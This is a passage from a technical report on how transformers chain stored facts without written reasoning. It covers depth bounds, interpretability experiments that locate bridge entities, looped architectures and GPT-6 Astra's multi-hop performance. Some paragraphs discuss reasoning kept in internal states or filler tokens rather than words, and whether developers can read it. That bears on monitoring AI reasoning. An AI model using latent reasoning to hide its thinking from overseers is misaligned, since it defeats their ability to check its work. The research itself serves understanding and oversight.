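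In Yuekun Yao and colleagues' experiments with facts stored in the weights, the number of layers grew by one per hop, and they proved linear growth under an assumption about attention. The two results barely differ for short chains:

| Hops | Layers with doubling | Layers at one per extra hop |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 8 | 5 | 9 |
| 16 | 6 | 17 |

The second column is the number that Sanford and colleagues prove sufficient. The third continues the pattern in Yao's results, which go up to four hops, counting 90% accuracy as success.

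The difference depends mainly on whether the facts are in the prompt or in the weights. Doubling requires the network to compute where C leads before that result is needed at A. When the facts are in the prompt, C has its own position where the network can do this. When they are in the weights, the prompt names only A, so no position is available to compute where C leads. The network could then jump two steps at once only if its weights already linked A directly to C, which would mean it had memorised the composed fact.

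The proofs also differ in what they restrict. Those by Peng and colleagues and by Sanford and colleagues limit only what passes between positions, and allow any computation on the vector at each position. A network with such unlimited MLPs could store every composed answer and look up a whole chain in one layer, so these lower bounds place no limit on chains of stored facts. A useful bound has to limit how much an MLP can store or compute, or restrict the network in some other way, as Yao and colleagues do.

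Even when the facts are in the prompt, a network may learn a slower method than doubling the number of hops it covers with each layer. Guo and colleagues' network follows links one at a time and would need another layer for each additional hop. Sanford and colleagues trained a six-layer network on chains of up to 16 hops, which it could hardly have followed without doubling.

### Chains of any length and the power of written steps

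Peng and colleagues also consider transformers with any fixed number of layers. An ordinary computer can calculate such a network's output using working memory that grows only with the logarithm of the prompt's length, by recomputing the results of earlier layers whenever it needs them. Problems that can be solved with this little memory form the class L.

Reachability seems harder. The task is to determine whether any path leads from one point in a network of links to another. It belongs to NL, the class of problems solvable by machines that have equally little memory but can also guess which link to take. If L ≠ NL, as most theorists believe, no model with a fixed number of layers can solve reachability for prompts of every length.

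A multi-hop question is easier because each fact leads to only one entity. Following the chain requires remembering only the current entity and the number of hops left, so the problem is in L, and L ≠ NL would not prevent a fixed-depth transformer from solving it. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved a tighter limit, showing that fixed-depth transformers stay within TC⁰, the class of problems solvable by fixed-depth circuits with gates that can count. The class NC¹ contains TC⁰ and allows circuit depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length. If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no fixed-depth transformer can follow chains of every length.

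Written steps can remove this limit. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal relate a transformer's power to how many tokens it may write before answering:

| Tokens written, relative to input length | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Only slightly more than with an immediate answer |
| Linear | At least every task that tracks one of a fixed number of states through a sequence |
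| Polynomial | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The transformer can use its written tokens as a record of a computer's operations. Each token records what the computer wrote and where, and attention finds the latest entry for any memory cell. The constructions in the last two rows slightly modify how the network rescales its vectors, but they don't rely on any unproved hypothesis. Proving that a network can't do as much when it answers immediately would require an unproved hypothesis, such as TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

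Written reasoning gives a one-layer network only a limited advantage, and the proof is unconditional. Sanford and colleagues show that such a network must write at least *k* tokens to follow *k* hops, unless it is very wide. Peng and colleagues prove a similar bound, but with the constants in their proof, the bound for a layer the size of Llama 3.1 8B's doesn't cover even one step until the table has about 650 million entries.

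Extra layers can also replace written steps. Merrill and Sabharwal's *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) proves that depth proportional to the logarithm of the input length is enough for tracking states and for reachability. The method for reachability also uses doubling. One point can reach another within eight steps if it can reach some midpoint within four and the midpoint can reach the other point within four. The method checks all the midpoints in parallel, using a filler token for every combination of start, midpoint and end. A network of 50 points, like those in Detkov and colleagues' tests, would need 125,000 filler tokens. The construction does not depend on unproved assumptions, but, as with written steps, the claim that fixed depth is not enough relies on an unproved hypothesis.

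### The hypotheses after October 2026

These results rely on three main hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Result that depends on it |
|---|---|
| L ≠ NL | No fixed number of layers solves reachability for every prompt length |
| TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ | No fixed number of layers follows chains of every length, so written steps and growing depth add power |
| One-versus-two-cycle conjecture | Depth must grow at least in proportion to log *k* for *k* hops in Sanford and colleagues' task |

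None of them is the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI's AI refuted in October 2026. That hypothesis was that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time in the number of variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, lists results that assumed it, including lower bounds on the time needed to find groups of mutually connected points in a network. These results are now unsupported, though they may still be true.

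The faster 3-SAT algorithm gives no reason to doubt the three hypotheses in the table. Computers can already solve reachability quickly, and L ≠ NL concerns only how much memory it takes. TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ concerns the depth of circuits for problems that are also quick to solve. The one-versus-two-cycle conjecture concerns many machines with small memories that exchange messages in rounds. It holds that they need a number of rounds proportional to log *N* to tell one ring of *N* points from two rings of half that size. Each machine may already do unlimited computation between rounds, so a faster 3-SAT algorithm would not reduce the number of rounds.

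*OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists a proof, also by OpenAI's AI, that random choices give a machine with logarithmic memory no extra power (L = RL = BPL). The proof does not settle L versus NL, because NL allows guesses that always turn out right if any can, which is a stronger ability than choosing at random. All three hypotheses still appear to be open.

These questions may not stay open for long. In November 2026, AI systems from Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P versus NP, although Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in December that P versus NP was still open. Proving L ≠ NL would make the limit on reachability unconditional. Proving L = NL would remove Peng and colleagues' argument for that limit, but would not show that a transformer can solve reachability, because fixed-depth transformers belong to the smaller class TC⁰.

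### Three hops in a network of 100 layers

None of these bounds prevents a network of about 100 layers from chaining three facts. Three layers are enough in Sanford and colleagues' construction when the facts are in the prompt, while Yao and colleagues' small networks needed four layers to chain stored facts. If each extra hop continued to require one more layer, 100 layers would allow 99 hops.

A large model probably uses more than one layer for each lookup, since Hochman and colleagues found that recalling a single fact takes several. But even at 20 layers per lookup, 100 layers would have room for five lookups in a row. The limits on fixed depth don't apply to a chain this short, because they concern chains that grow without bound. Peng and colleagues note that their limit applies only when the number of steps exceeds roughly the logarithm of the prompt's length, which is about 17 for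 a prompt of 100,000 tokens.

Gemini 3 Pro's 34% on three-hop questions and near-chance score on four-hop questions are therefore not evidence that it has reached a mathematical limit on transformers. It may be able to use far fewer of its layers for successive hops than it has, if training stored the facts for later hops in layers that run too early. The bounds can't be used to determine whether this happens, because they account for the number of layers but not for which facts each layer has learned to retrieve.

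## What happens inside the network during a two-hop question

Researchers test whether a network reaches the bridge entity too late to look up the second fact by examining its internal states as it answers. They read a state as words, copy it to another place, or replace part of it and check whether the answer changes. Reading a state can show that it contains the bridge entity, but researchers have to change the state to show that the network uses that entity.

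### Recall of the bridge entity

In early 2024, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 2 on 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They took the model's state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and used the logit lens, which computes next-word probabilities from a state as if it came from the last layer. They measured recall of the bridge entity by the log probability of "Stevie".

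One such value means little by itself, so they compared values across prompts. A model that identifies the singer should recall "Stevie" more strongly after "the singer of 'Superstition'" than after "the singer of 'Thriller'" or "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'". By chance, the value would be higher in half of the comparisons.

They then tested whether more recall improves the answer. If the model uses Stevie Wonder to find the mother, its predictions for the two-hop prompt should resemble those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". Yang and colleagues worked out which small change to the state would raise recall fastest:

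changed state = state + *α* × (direction in which recall rises fastest)

They then checked whether the two sets of predictions became more alike as *α* rose from zero. The table gives the share of prompts that passed each test at the best layer.

| Test | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall is higher than with another song | 71% | 72% | 78% | 50% |
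| Recall is higher than with another relation | 63% | 64% | 76% | 50% |
| More recall makes the predictions more alike | 64% | 65% | 61% | 50% |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the lack of growth in the last row could be why the compositionality gap stayed constant in GPT-3.

The last test is weak evidence about accuracy, because a tiny improvement counts the same as a large one, and the model's answer about Stevie Wonder's mother may be wrong. In the smallest model, at most 46% of prompts passed both the song test and the last test at the same layer, which is about what two unrelated tests would give (0.71 × 0.64, or 45%). Results also varied widely from the average by type of question. On prompts about the president of the country with a given national anthem, the largest model passed the song test every time and the last test 82% of the time.

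### Finding the bridge too late

The logit lens works poorly in early layers, which represent information differently from the last layer. Biran and colleagues therefore used Patchscopes, a method that copies a state into an unrelated prompt and lets the model continue. Their prompt describes Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung in a few words each and ends with the placeholder "x". They replaced the state at "x" with the state at "Imagine" in the question prompt "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". If the model went on to write about John Lennon, they counted the bridge entity as readable.

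In six open models with 32 to 80 layers, the bridge was readable at the end of the description in 41% to 78% of cases. The final answer appeared in later layers, at the last token of the prompt. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the bridge first became readable at layer 8 on average and the answer at layer 17, for questions the model answered correctly. Biran and colleagues also blocked attention from the last token to the end of the description, seven layers at a time, to see whether the answer changed. By using this test or reading the bridge at the last token, they detected information passing between the two positions in 71% to 97% of cases, mostly in the middle layers.

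This suggests why a model can store both facts and still fail to combine them. The second lookup can use only the layers that remain after the bridge reaches the last token. If the network can retrieve John Lennon's spouse only in lower layers, the lookup fails because those layers have already run.

To test this explanation, Biran and colleagues copied a state from a later layer back to an earlier one, at the same position in the same prompt, and continued the computation from there. With this method, which they call back-patching, a state copied from layer 20 to layer 8 passes through layers 9 to 20 a second time. The table shows how many wrong answers back-patching corrected among questions for which the model had stored both facts.

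| Model | Copied at the end of the description | Copied at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41% | 42% |
| Llama 2 13B | 32% | 36% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B | 57% | 58% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B | 63% | 62% |

These figures are upper limits, because Biran and colleagues tried every pair of layers and counted a question as repaired if any pair gave the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 496 such pairs, so some repairs may be due to chance. They don't offer back-patching as a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair will work.

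Not all the repairs suggest that the model identified the bridge too late. At the end of the description, copying worked best from the lower layers, where the model is still identifying the bridge, so it probably helped with the first lookup. At the last token, copying worked best from upper layers to lower ones, as expected if the bridge comes too late. But in some models, the bridge appeared hardly later in failures than in successes. In Llama 2 7B, it first became readable at layer 9.1 on average when the model failed and at 8.9 when it succeeded. The bridge can also have the wrong form for the second lookup, as Shi found with edited facts, and extra processing might correct that too.

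In 33% to 65% of the failures, Patchscopes decoded the right answer from the state at the last token. The second lookup may have partly worked in these cases without determining the output. Alternatively, Patchscopes may have completed the lookup itself, because it runs the copied state through more layers.

### Swapping the bridge for another entity

If the network uses the bridge entity, replacing that entity with another should change the answer to match. Lindsey and colleagues tested this on their Dallas example, which asks for the capital of the state Dallas is in. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers "Austin", which is correct.

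The researchers first built a more readable approximation of the model by replacing its MLPs with 30 million features, many of which are active for a recognisable concept, such as Texas. They then traced how the features affected one another on this prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" a more likely output. A shortcut from Dallas to "Austin" also operated alongside this two-step route.

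Because an approximation can be wrong, Lindsey and colleagues checked the result in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly changed the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals.

To swap Texas for California, the researchers ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and identified the features for California. Then, on the original Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento".

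A memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain that answer, so the second lookup must be able to use whichever state it receives. The swap doesn't show how much the two-step route and the shortcut each contributed to the original answer, because a strong enough change could override a shortcut that normally matters. The swap is also a single, selected example. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried.

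In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) made such swaps on a larger scale in newer Claude models. They read states with a Jacobian lens. For each layer, this lens estimates how a small change to the state affects the words the model produces from that point on, averaged over 1,000 texts. It works at earlier layers than the logit lens does.

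When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", researchers could read "spider" in its middle layers, although the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the part of the model's internal state that represents "spider" for the one that represents "ant" changed its top answer from 8 to 6. The researchers repeated this on 50 two-hop prompts, each time replacing the intermediate concept with a random one from the same category. The answer that matched the replacement became the top answer in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

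Such a swap might work only because the vector for "spider" contains a trace of "8", in which case the researchers would have been swapping answers without noticing. To check this, they also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap worked. The bridge swap took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network, which suggests that the model uses the bridge before it has computed the answer.

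The trials in which the swap failed are harder to interpret. The model may have taken a shortcut, or the swap may have changed only part of its representation of the bridge. In a related test, the researchers swapped countries, animals, months and numbers that were named in the prompt. The expected answer was the model's top answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Most failures involved concepts that were only weakly readable before the swap.

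### Readable but unused

A concept can be readable in a network that isn't using it for the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 short passages with different tasks. When the passage was in Spanish, the word "Spanish" was readable in the network during every task. Replacing that internal "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's example of a famous author in the passage's language from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But after the same swap, the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

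Even when the bridge entity can be read from inside the network, the model may not use it to produce the answer. For example, a model could identify Stevie Wonder from "the singer of 'Superstition'" but still get his mother's name from a memorised link between her and the song.

However, a tool may read only part of what a network represents. Gurnee and colleagues built fuller representations of bridge entities by averaging Sonnet 4.5's states over several prompts that implied the same entity. The Jacobian lens could read only about 10% to 15% of each representation (measured by variance), yet swapping that part alone changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28%, and in only 6% when the researchers held the readable part fixed. In this model, then, the answer seems to depend mostly on the readable part. That may not hold for other models or for the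 logit lens, which almost never found the bridge entity in Shi's tests of Qwen2.5-7B even though the model answered three quarters of the questions.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

If a network always did its lookups in order, the bridge entity would become readable before the answer. *Layer-Order Inversion* reports many cases in which it did not. The researchers applied Patchscopes to MQuAKE questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. They looked for the first bridge entity at the last token of the subject's name and for the final answer at the last token of the question. The percentages below cover only questions in which both were readable.

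| Hops | Questions | Answer readable before the first bridge | Average first layer, bridge | Average first layer, answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 258 | 37% | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| 3 | 185 | 46% | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 116 | 70% | 5.6 | 4.2 |

On average, two-hop questions still follow the expected order. This may be why earlier studies, which mostly used two hops, did not report the reversal.

The researchers propose that early layers recall many associated entities at once, possibly including the answer, and that attention in later layers selects among them. To test whether the early recall matters, they disturbed states in early layers and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, disturbing the last few tokens of the question did more damage than disturbing the subject. Disturbing those last tokens did much less damage in Llama 3 8B, a stronger model. The early answer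 may therefore work like a first guess that weaker models depend on more.

On this account, back-patching may instead work because a late state at the last token already contains the answer, and copying it to an early layer strengthens that guess. The corrections Biran and colleagues report fit this explanation as well as they fit the idea that back-patching gives the model a second chance at the lookup.

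But an early readable answer doesn't show that the network skipped the bridge. The researchers didn't filter out questions that could be answered by shortcuts, so a likely guess or a memorised link could put the answer in an early layer while the ordinary lookups continued in later layers. Patchscopes is also noisy in early layers, where it can produce the name of a common country by accident. When the researchers kept only the 10% of outputs most similar to the question, the answer's average lead on four-hop questions shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 or 0.8, depending on how they applied the filter.

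Models are less able to rely on memorised links when they do calculations. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The top-ranked word readable from the model's internal states was first the intermediate value 21, then 42, and the answer 49 only in the final layers. Changing the states in these layers confirmed that the model used the values in that order.

### Two routes to the answer

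Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the same model can produce right answers with or without a readable bridge. They applied the logit lens to Llama 3 3B at every token from the subject to the point where the answer begins, and recorded the bridge's best rank among all possible next words. They considered only questions that the model answered correctly and whose individual facts it knew. Twelve of their 18 tasks had enough such questions.

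In one task, the model had to give the Spanish opposite of an English word, such as "auténtico" for "bogus". The English opposite, here "authentic", was usually clearly readable before the Spanish word. When the model had to give the birth year of a film's director, the director was almost never readable. In 82% of cases across all tasks, the bridge either reached the top two words or never entered the top ten.

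What best predicts the route is how simply the network's own word vectors connect the subject to the answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested whether adding one fixed vector *t* would turn subjects into answers:

answer vector ≈ subject vector + *t*

The researchers fitted one *t* for each task on 100 examples, then measured how closely the sum matched the answer's direction on the rest. The bridge was less readable in tasks where the match was closer. Closeness of match accounted for 65% of the variation in readability between tasks (*r*² = 0.65), and for 61% to 75% in four other models. When a single addition to the subject's representation comes close to the answer's, the bridge may be unnecessary. They suggest that a model handles such a task as a single learned relation and combines separate lookups only for pairs of relations that it has not represented this simply.

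The results for birth years may have a less interesting explanation. Llama 3 splits a year such as 1942 into two tokens, "194" and "2", and the analysis covers only the forward pass that produces the first. The model might predict the decade from the film's title and look up the director only in the next pass, which produces the last digit. The fixed vector would also fit well if the vectors for different decades are similar, as they probably are.

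The prompts may also have favoured the direct route. Khandelwal and Pavlick left the relations unnamed to avoid pushing the model towards composing, whereas Yang et al. and Biran et al. used prompts that spell out both relations.

To test whether the model uses a readable bridge, Khandelwal and Pavlick copied states between tasks that share a first step. In one test, they took a state from a run that gives the German opposite of one word and inserted it into a run that gives the Spanish opposite of another. If the state carries the first word's opposite and the model uses it, the output should move towards that opposite in Spanish. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original answer's score fell by 0.95 and the expected new answer's score rose by 0.20. The score of the German version rose by 0.24, so the state also carried either the German word or the request for German. The effects were smaller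 for questions about the companies behind products, but among those questions they were larger when the bridge had been readable.

The model can answer wrongly even when the bridge is readable. Within individual tasks, the bridge was often just as readable when the model got the composed question wrong as when it got it right, although the averages over all tasks suggested a difference.

### Intermediate results in filler tokens

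Researchers can also use filler tokens, which raise accuracy on some of these questions, to see where a network keeps its intermediate results. Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to DeepSeek V3 as it added two recalled numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, with ten dots as filler before the answer. The first number was most readable at the first few dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the facts but failed to combine them.

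Brauer and colleagues also recovered the bridge in two-hop questions that ask for a letter of a city's or an element's name. They combined the readings from all the filler positions into one ranked list of tokens. When the model had answered correctly, the name was among the top two words in 67% of cases for DeepSeek and 62% for Kimi K2. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which saw only the top 50 tokens and not the question, included the right name in its first two guesses 93% of the time for DeepSeek and 90% for Kimi K2. A model can therefore write only dots while someone with access to its internal states can still identify the bridge.

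An experiment tested whether DeepSeek uses the information readable at the dots by copying states between pairs of sums that differed in only one of their two numbers. Copying all the filler positions moved the other sum's answer up 70 places among the candidates for the next token. Copying only the 12 positions where the first number was often readable moved it up 65 places, while copying the other 41 moved it up only 12. The network therefore used the number from the same positions where it was readable. These tests covered sums and equations but not the questions about city and element names, so the evidence that DeepSeek uses a readable bridge entity between two stored facts is less direct.

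## Models that run their layers more than once

Biran and colleagues corrected some two-hop failures with back-patching, which feeds a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one. A looped transformer passes its hidden states through the same layers repeatedly on every question, and training can adapt the layers to this reuse.

### What a second pass adds

A two-pass looped transformer runs its stack of layers twice before it chooses a token:

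state after pass 1 = *f*(input vectors)

state after pass 2 = *f*(state after pass 1)

Here *f* is the whole stack, which has the same weights in both passes. On the Tesla question, such a network could work like this:

1. In the first pass, the layers retrieve Tesla's age at death, and the state at one position comes to represent 86.
2. That state goes back to the bottom of the stack.
3. In the second pass, the layers that hold facts about elements receive 86 and retrieve radon.

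Unlike an ordinary network, it needs only one copy of each fact, because every layer runs in both passes.

Looping takes more computation but no extra storage. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives the example of Nanbeige 4.2, an open 3-billion-parameter model that runs its 22 layers twice. Text passes through 44 layers, which takes almost twice the computation, but the model stays the size of a 22-layer one. Its developers found that running the layers more than twice barely improved the model further.

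A loop sends the model's whole internal state back to the early layers. That state can carry far more information than a word such as "86", which is all that written reasoning sends back. But the early layers may not be able to use the state, because they normally receive words.

### Small networks that combine unused facts

In *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026) trained four-layer networks on 40,000 invented facts, 5% of which never appeared in a two-hop example. A network that ran its layers once never learned to combine that 5%. With two passes through its layers, it learned to do so after seeing the training data about 7,000 times, and with four passes it needed about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer network, which does as much computing as four layers run twice, still scored zero. It found the bridge entity but failed at the second lookup.

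More passes also let networks follow longer chains. In a smaller world of 200 entities, Kohli and colleagues trained networks on one chain length at a time, adding a hop whenever accuracy reached 95%. They then tested the networks with longer chains and more passes than in training.

| Passes in training | Longest chain learned | Longest chain answered with extra passes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 hops | 17 hops |
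| 8 | 16 hops | 24 hops |

Running four layers eight times gives 32 layers of computation, or two per hop for a 16-hop chain. Most of the training was spent learning the short chains. One network needed over 1.3 million training steps to master four hops but few more to reach 19, which suggests that the hard part was learning to reuse the same lookup.

Extra passes eventually do harm. The right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer grew with each pass up to a peak and then shrank, and the peak was lower for longer chains. Kohli and colleagues call this overthinking. The long chains used only facts that the networks had seen in composed questions during training, so the experiment doesn't show that a looped network can chain together many facts it has never seen used that way.

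### The right bridge in the wrong form

Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *DiscoLoop*, got much worse results from a looped network. They used the invented world that Zhang and Chen later adopted, in which half of the entities never appear in two-hop training examples. After long training, their two-pass network correctly answered 71.1% of new combinations in the half that did appear, but only 8.3% of questions in the other half.

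The first lookup worked in both halves: after the first pass, the network gave the correct bridge entity a probability of almost 1. But the state holding that entity was not very similar to the bridge's input vector, which enters the first layer when the word appears in a prompt. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, the similarity was 0.33 for practised facts and 0.27 for unused ones.

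Fu and colleagues then changed that state between the passes, without any retraining:

new state = (1 − *α*) × old state + *α* × input vector of the most likely word

Accuracy on unused facts rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with *α* at 0.1, and approached 100% with *α* at about 0.5. The network had therefore stored everything it needed, and had failed because the second pass received the bridge entity in an unfamiliar form.

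Where the second lookup begins probably explains why this seems to conflict with Shi's finding that training the bridge towards its input vector hardly helped Qwen2.5 7B. In an ordinary model, the second lookup begins partway up the stack, where layers normally receive partly processed states, whereas in a looped model it can begin at the first layer, which normally receives input vectors.

DiscoLoop, the network design that Fu and colleagues built on this result, makes the correction at every position:

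input to the next pass = state + *g* × Σ *p*(*w*) × input vector of *w*

Here *p*(*w*) is the probability that the state gives to word *w*, and *g* sets the strength of the correction. The network also rescales the sum before adding it. If the state gives the bridge a probability near 1, the sum is close to the bridge's input vector. DiscoLoop reached near-perfect accuracy in both halves of the world and about 95% on unused facts when the researchers wrote the questions as English sentences. It also combined many unused facts in three-hop questions, on which the plain looped network failed completely.

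Among 440-million-parameter models trained on 20 billion tokens of ordinary text, DiscoLoop averaged 50.5% on seven standard tests, compared with 49.3% for a plain looped model. The gain is small, and none of the seven tests isolates multi-hop recall.

### Training on every word

The successes so far came from networks that learned to predict only the final answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token. Zhang and Chen tested whether this matters by writing the same facts in a small language with sentences like "Barack's wife's birth year is 1964". In this format, a plain looped network, an ordinary eight-layer network and DiscoLoop each answered at most 1.2% of questions about unused facts correctly, whether they learned to predict every token or only the answers.

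Zhang and Chen think the amount of practice explains why the plain loop failed here and succeeded for Kohli and colleagues. Their networks trained on two or four two-hop examples per practised fact, while Kohli and colleagues' networks trained on about seven. Another difference is that Kohli and colleagues withheld 5% of facts at random, so an entity in an unused fact had usually served as a bridge in examples that used its other facts. In Zhang and Chen's world, entities in the unused half had never served as bridges.

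They propose three conditions for combining unused facts:

- Both lookups use the computation that answers single-fact questions.
- The bridge enters the second lookup as its input vector.
- The position that gives the answer cannot copy an answer from the first pass. If it can, the training examples stop exercising the second lookup.

An ordinary network doesn't meet the first condition because its two lookups use different layers. A plain loop doesn't meet the second, and DiscoLoop doesn't meet the third because it also feeds the first-pass answer back to the answer position. When Zhang and Chen removed that feedback and used Fu and colleagues' original format, DiscoLoop correctly answered 97% of questions about unused facts in one run and 100% in another.

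Their own design, Baton, gives each position a separate slot. After the first pass, the network writes its prediction into the slot as an input vector, and later positions can read it during the second pass. Baton-H takes this prediction from the network's main state. Baton-Q₀ computes it in a separate stream that has no training target of its own. The table gives the range over several runs.

| Design and training | Highest accuracy on unused facts | Accuracy at the end |
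|---|---|---|
| Baton-H, answers only | 99–100% | 96–100% |
| Baton-Q₀, answers only | 98–100% | 96–100% |
| Baton-H, every word | 0% | 0% |
| Baton-Q₀, every word | 50–98% | 14–86% |

Baton-H fails in the third row because ordinary training makes it predict "birth year" after "Barack's wife's", at the same position where it should be working out "Michelle". When Zhang and Chen removed this one training target, accuracy peaked at 81–98% but later fell to 13% or less.

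They also tested the second condition on its own by passing Baton-Q₀'s raw internal state to the slot instead of the input vector. Accuracy on unused facts fell to 3% or less, although the network still identified the right bridge for at least 99.9% of those questions. Accuracy on new combinations of practised facts stayed at 92–94%. Practice can evidently teach a network to read a bridge in an unusual form, but only for entities it has practised with.

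The decline in the last row remains unexplained. As accuracy fell, the network still answered every question about a single fact and usually found the bridge, but it gradually lost the ability to do the second lookup. These results come from very small networks (about 3.4 million parameters for the plain loop) and one sentence pattern, but they do show that looping alone doesn't guarantee that a model can combine any two facts it has stored perfectly.

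### Short thoughts while reading the question

A model can also send intermediate results back to its early layers while it is still reading. *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (Amos, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) splits a question into chunks of a few tokens. After each chunk, a small added block uses the model's late-layer state to write a short thought, such as the name of a bridge entity. Another block compresses the thought into vectors and adds them to the next chunk at an early layer. The method doesn't add the thought to the text the model reads, so the context does not get longer.

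To train this, they took examples of written reasoning and attached each step to the earliest point in the question at which a reader could infer it. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 1.5B on two-hop questions, some about facts taught during fine-tuning and some about facts the model had already learned.

| Method | Newly taught facts | Facts already known |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 33.5% | 31.9% |
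| Coconut | 33.7% | 32.6% |
| Thinking States | 54.9% | 43.1% |
| Written reasoning | 54.8% | 43.1% |

Thinking States matched written reasoning and was about 20% faster. Coconut, which feeds the model's last internal state back as an input without turning it into words, barely improved on immediate answers. The difference fits Zhang and Chen's condition that the bridge should return as a word. However, Thinking States was also trained directly on what each thought should be, which may explain much of its advantage.

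By this report's definitions, Thinking States is closer to written reasoning than to latent composition, because the model produces the bridge in words. A developer could record those words, but would have to decode a looped network's intermediate states.

### GPT-6 Astra's longer chains

Shortly before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* drew attention to the model's design. According to Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, OpenAI used looping for part of the network. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes his statement and guesses that Astra makes three or four passes.

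The researcher Rohan Subramani then wrote 24 questions and asked them of Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. He told the models to answer immediately, ran each question at least 20 times per model, and checked that OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens for any of the 540 replies from each model. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every question. He estimates that Astra can handle roughly four to five hops, even when some facts are fairly rare, and that Sol can handle two to three.

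His most informative question asks which element's atomic number equals the number of letters in the surname of the inventor a capital city's airport is named after. One version names the city, Belgrade. The others describe it as the farthest-downstream capital on a river, and then make the model work out the river too.

| The question starts from | Steps, including the letter count | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
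|---|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 3 | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 4 | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm, a city on the Danube | 5 | 62% | 4% |
| Albert Einstein's birth city | 6 | 20% | 0% |

All four versions end with the same steps, so the later facts cannot explain the decline, although they might in Greenblatt's longer chains. The last fact added, that Einstein was born in Ulm, is well known, yet adding it cut Astra's accuracy by two thirds. Astra probably did not rely on guessing the inventor without finding the city, which a model might do because few international airports are named after inventors. If it had, the extra steps at the start should have made little difference.

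The exact percentages deserve less weight. The difference between 70% and 62%, on 50 attempts each, could easily be chance, and 20% means four right answers out of 20. More importantly, repeated attempts at one question show how reliably Astra answers that question, not how it would do on other five-step questions. Subramani wrote the questions by hand and describes the study as unsystematic. Some questions depend on spelling as well as facts, such as one that asks for a physicist whose first name begins like a grain. Astra got that one right every time and Sol never did. Both failed every time to decode a scrambled message. Nobody seems to have published the same test for GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4.

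A broader set of tests also shows a large jump. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's time horizon without written reasoning between 8 minutes and an hour, probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about three minutes for GPT-5.5. The estimate is rough because Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the 37 benchmarks, leaving too few hard tasks to fit a curve reliably. The direct fit gave 2.5 hours. The researchers lowered it to about 19 minutes by adding ten imaginary benchmarks of very long tasks and assuming that Astra would fail them all. Critics online questioned that assumption.

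### Is looping the cause?

Subramani leans towards looping as the explanation. A second pass gives the model another chance to retrieve facts from its early layers, and it carries over more information than a written token could. He first suspected that Astra had seen the test problems in training, but testing it on his own new questions made that much less likely. New wording doesn't rule out memorised links between parts of a chain, though.

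By his account, OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to looping. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, and Raschka (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning*, found it well ahead of GPT-5.6 in practically every category. Subramani objects that greater intelligence doesn't explain how the model can make more lookups in a row. Better training could make this possible without a loop, for instance by storing more facts in later layers or giving the model more practice with composed text.

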